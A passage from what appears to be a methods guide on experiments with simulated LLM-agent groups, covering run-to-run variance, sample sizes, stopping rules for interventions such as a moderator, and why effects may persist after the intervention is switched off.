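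Repeated runs are still necessary when the models' temperature (the randomness of their output) is set to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each coding agent ten times, and the scores varied about as much at zero as at the recommended settings. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and small differences in wording then led to different actions.

It can help to run each group twice, once with the intervention and once without. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, about 20 pairs are enough. The correlation may well be lower, since El and colleagues often saw identical groups end in different ways. Adding new groups also helps more than repeating the same few. In a trial with 27 independently developed versions of an agent's software, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimated that the smallest detectable gain was about 6.4 points. Unlimited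 repeats of each version would have lowered it only to about 5.9, because most of the variation was between versions. An operator who can do 36 runs should therefore use 36 sets of personas, spread over several questions, instead of running one set 36 times.

Seventy-two runs with the voting schedule described earlier, at 1,440 votes each, would take more than 100,000 votes, which could be too expensive. An operator who can't afford that can instead look for a change of 0.04, which takes nine or ten runs per condition, but smaller effects will go unnoticed.

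The variation between runs is worth reporting along with the average, because an intervention could make half the groups unanimous and split the other half while leaving the mean variance unchanged. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which ran its simulated forum 30 times, describes the variation between its runs rather than averaging it out.

### When to withdraw an intervention

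The rule for stopping should be as specific as the rule for starting. A reasonable version would end the intervention if any of the following occurred:

- Accuracy on the test questions falls by more than a margin chosen beforehand.
- Agents' public statements agree more while their private answers do not.
- Net opinion leaves the range seen in the baseline runs.
- The main measure hasn't improved after a fixed number of rounds.

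Checking the trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. With five checks, each at the 5% level, the chance is about 14%. An operator can stop the trial early if the results show harm, but should wait for the planned number of runs before declaring success.

Switching an intervention off may not undo its effects. De Marzo and colleagues slowly raised and lowered the number of fixed agents in a group and found that the same number could result in either majority, depending on which side had been stronger before. Similarly, if a moderator changes a group's majority opinion, the change could persist after the moderator is removed. The operator should therefore save the group's state before intervening and restart from that state if the intervention fails.

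Trial runs should continue for several rounds after the moderator leaves. If disagreement returns to its earlier level, the moderator reduced it only while present, and the operator has to decide whether to keep the moderator permanently.
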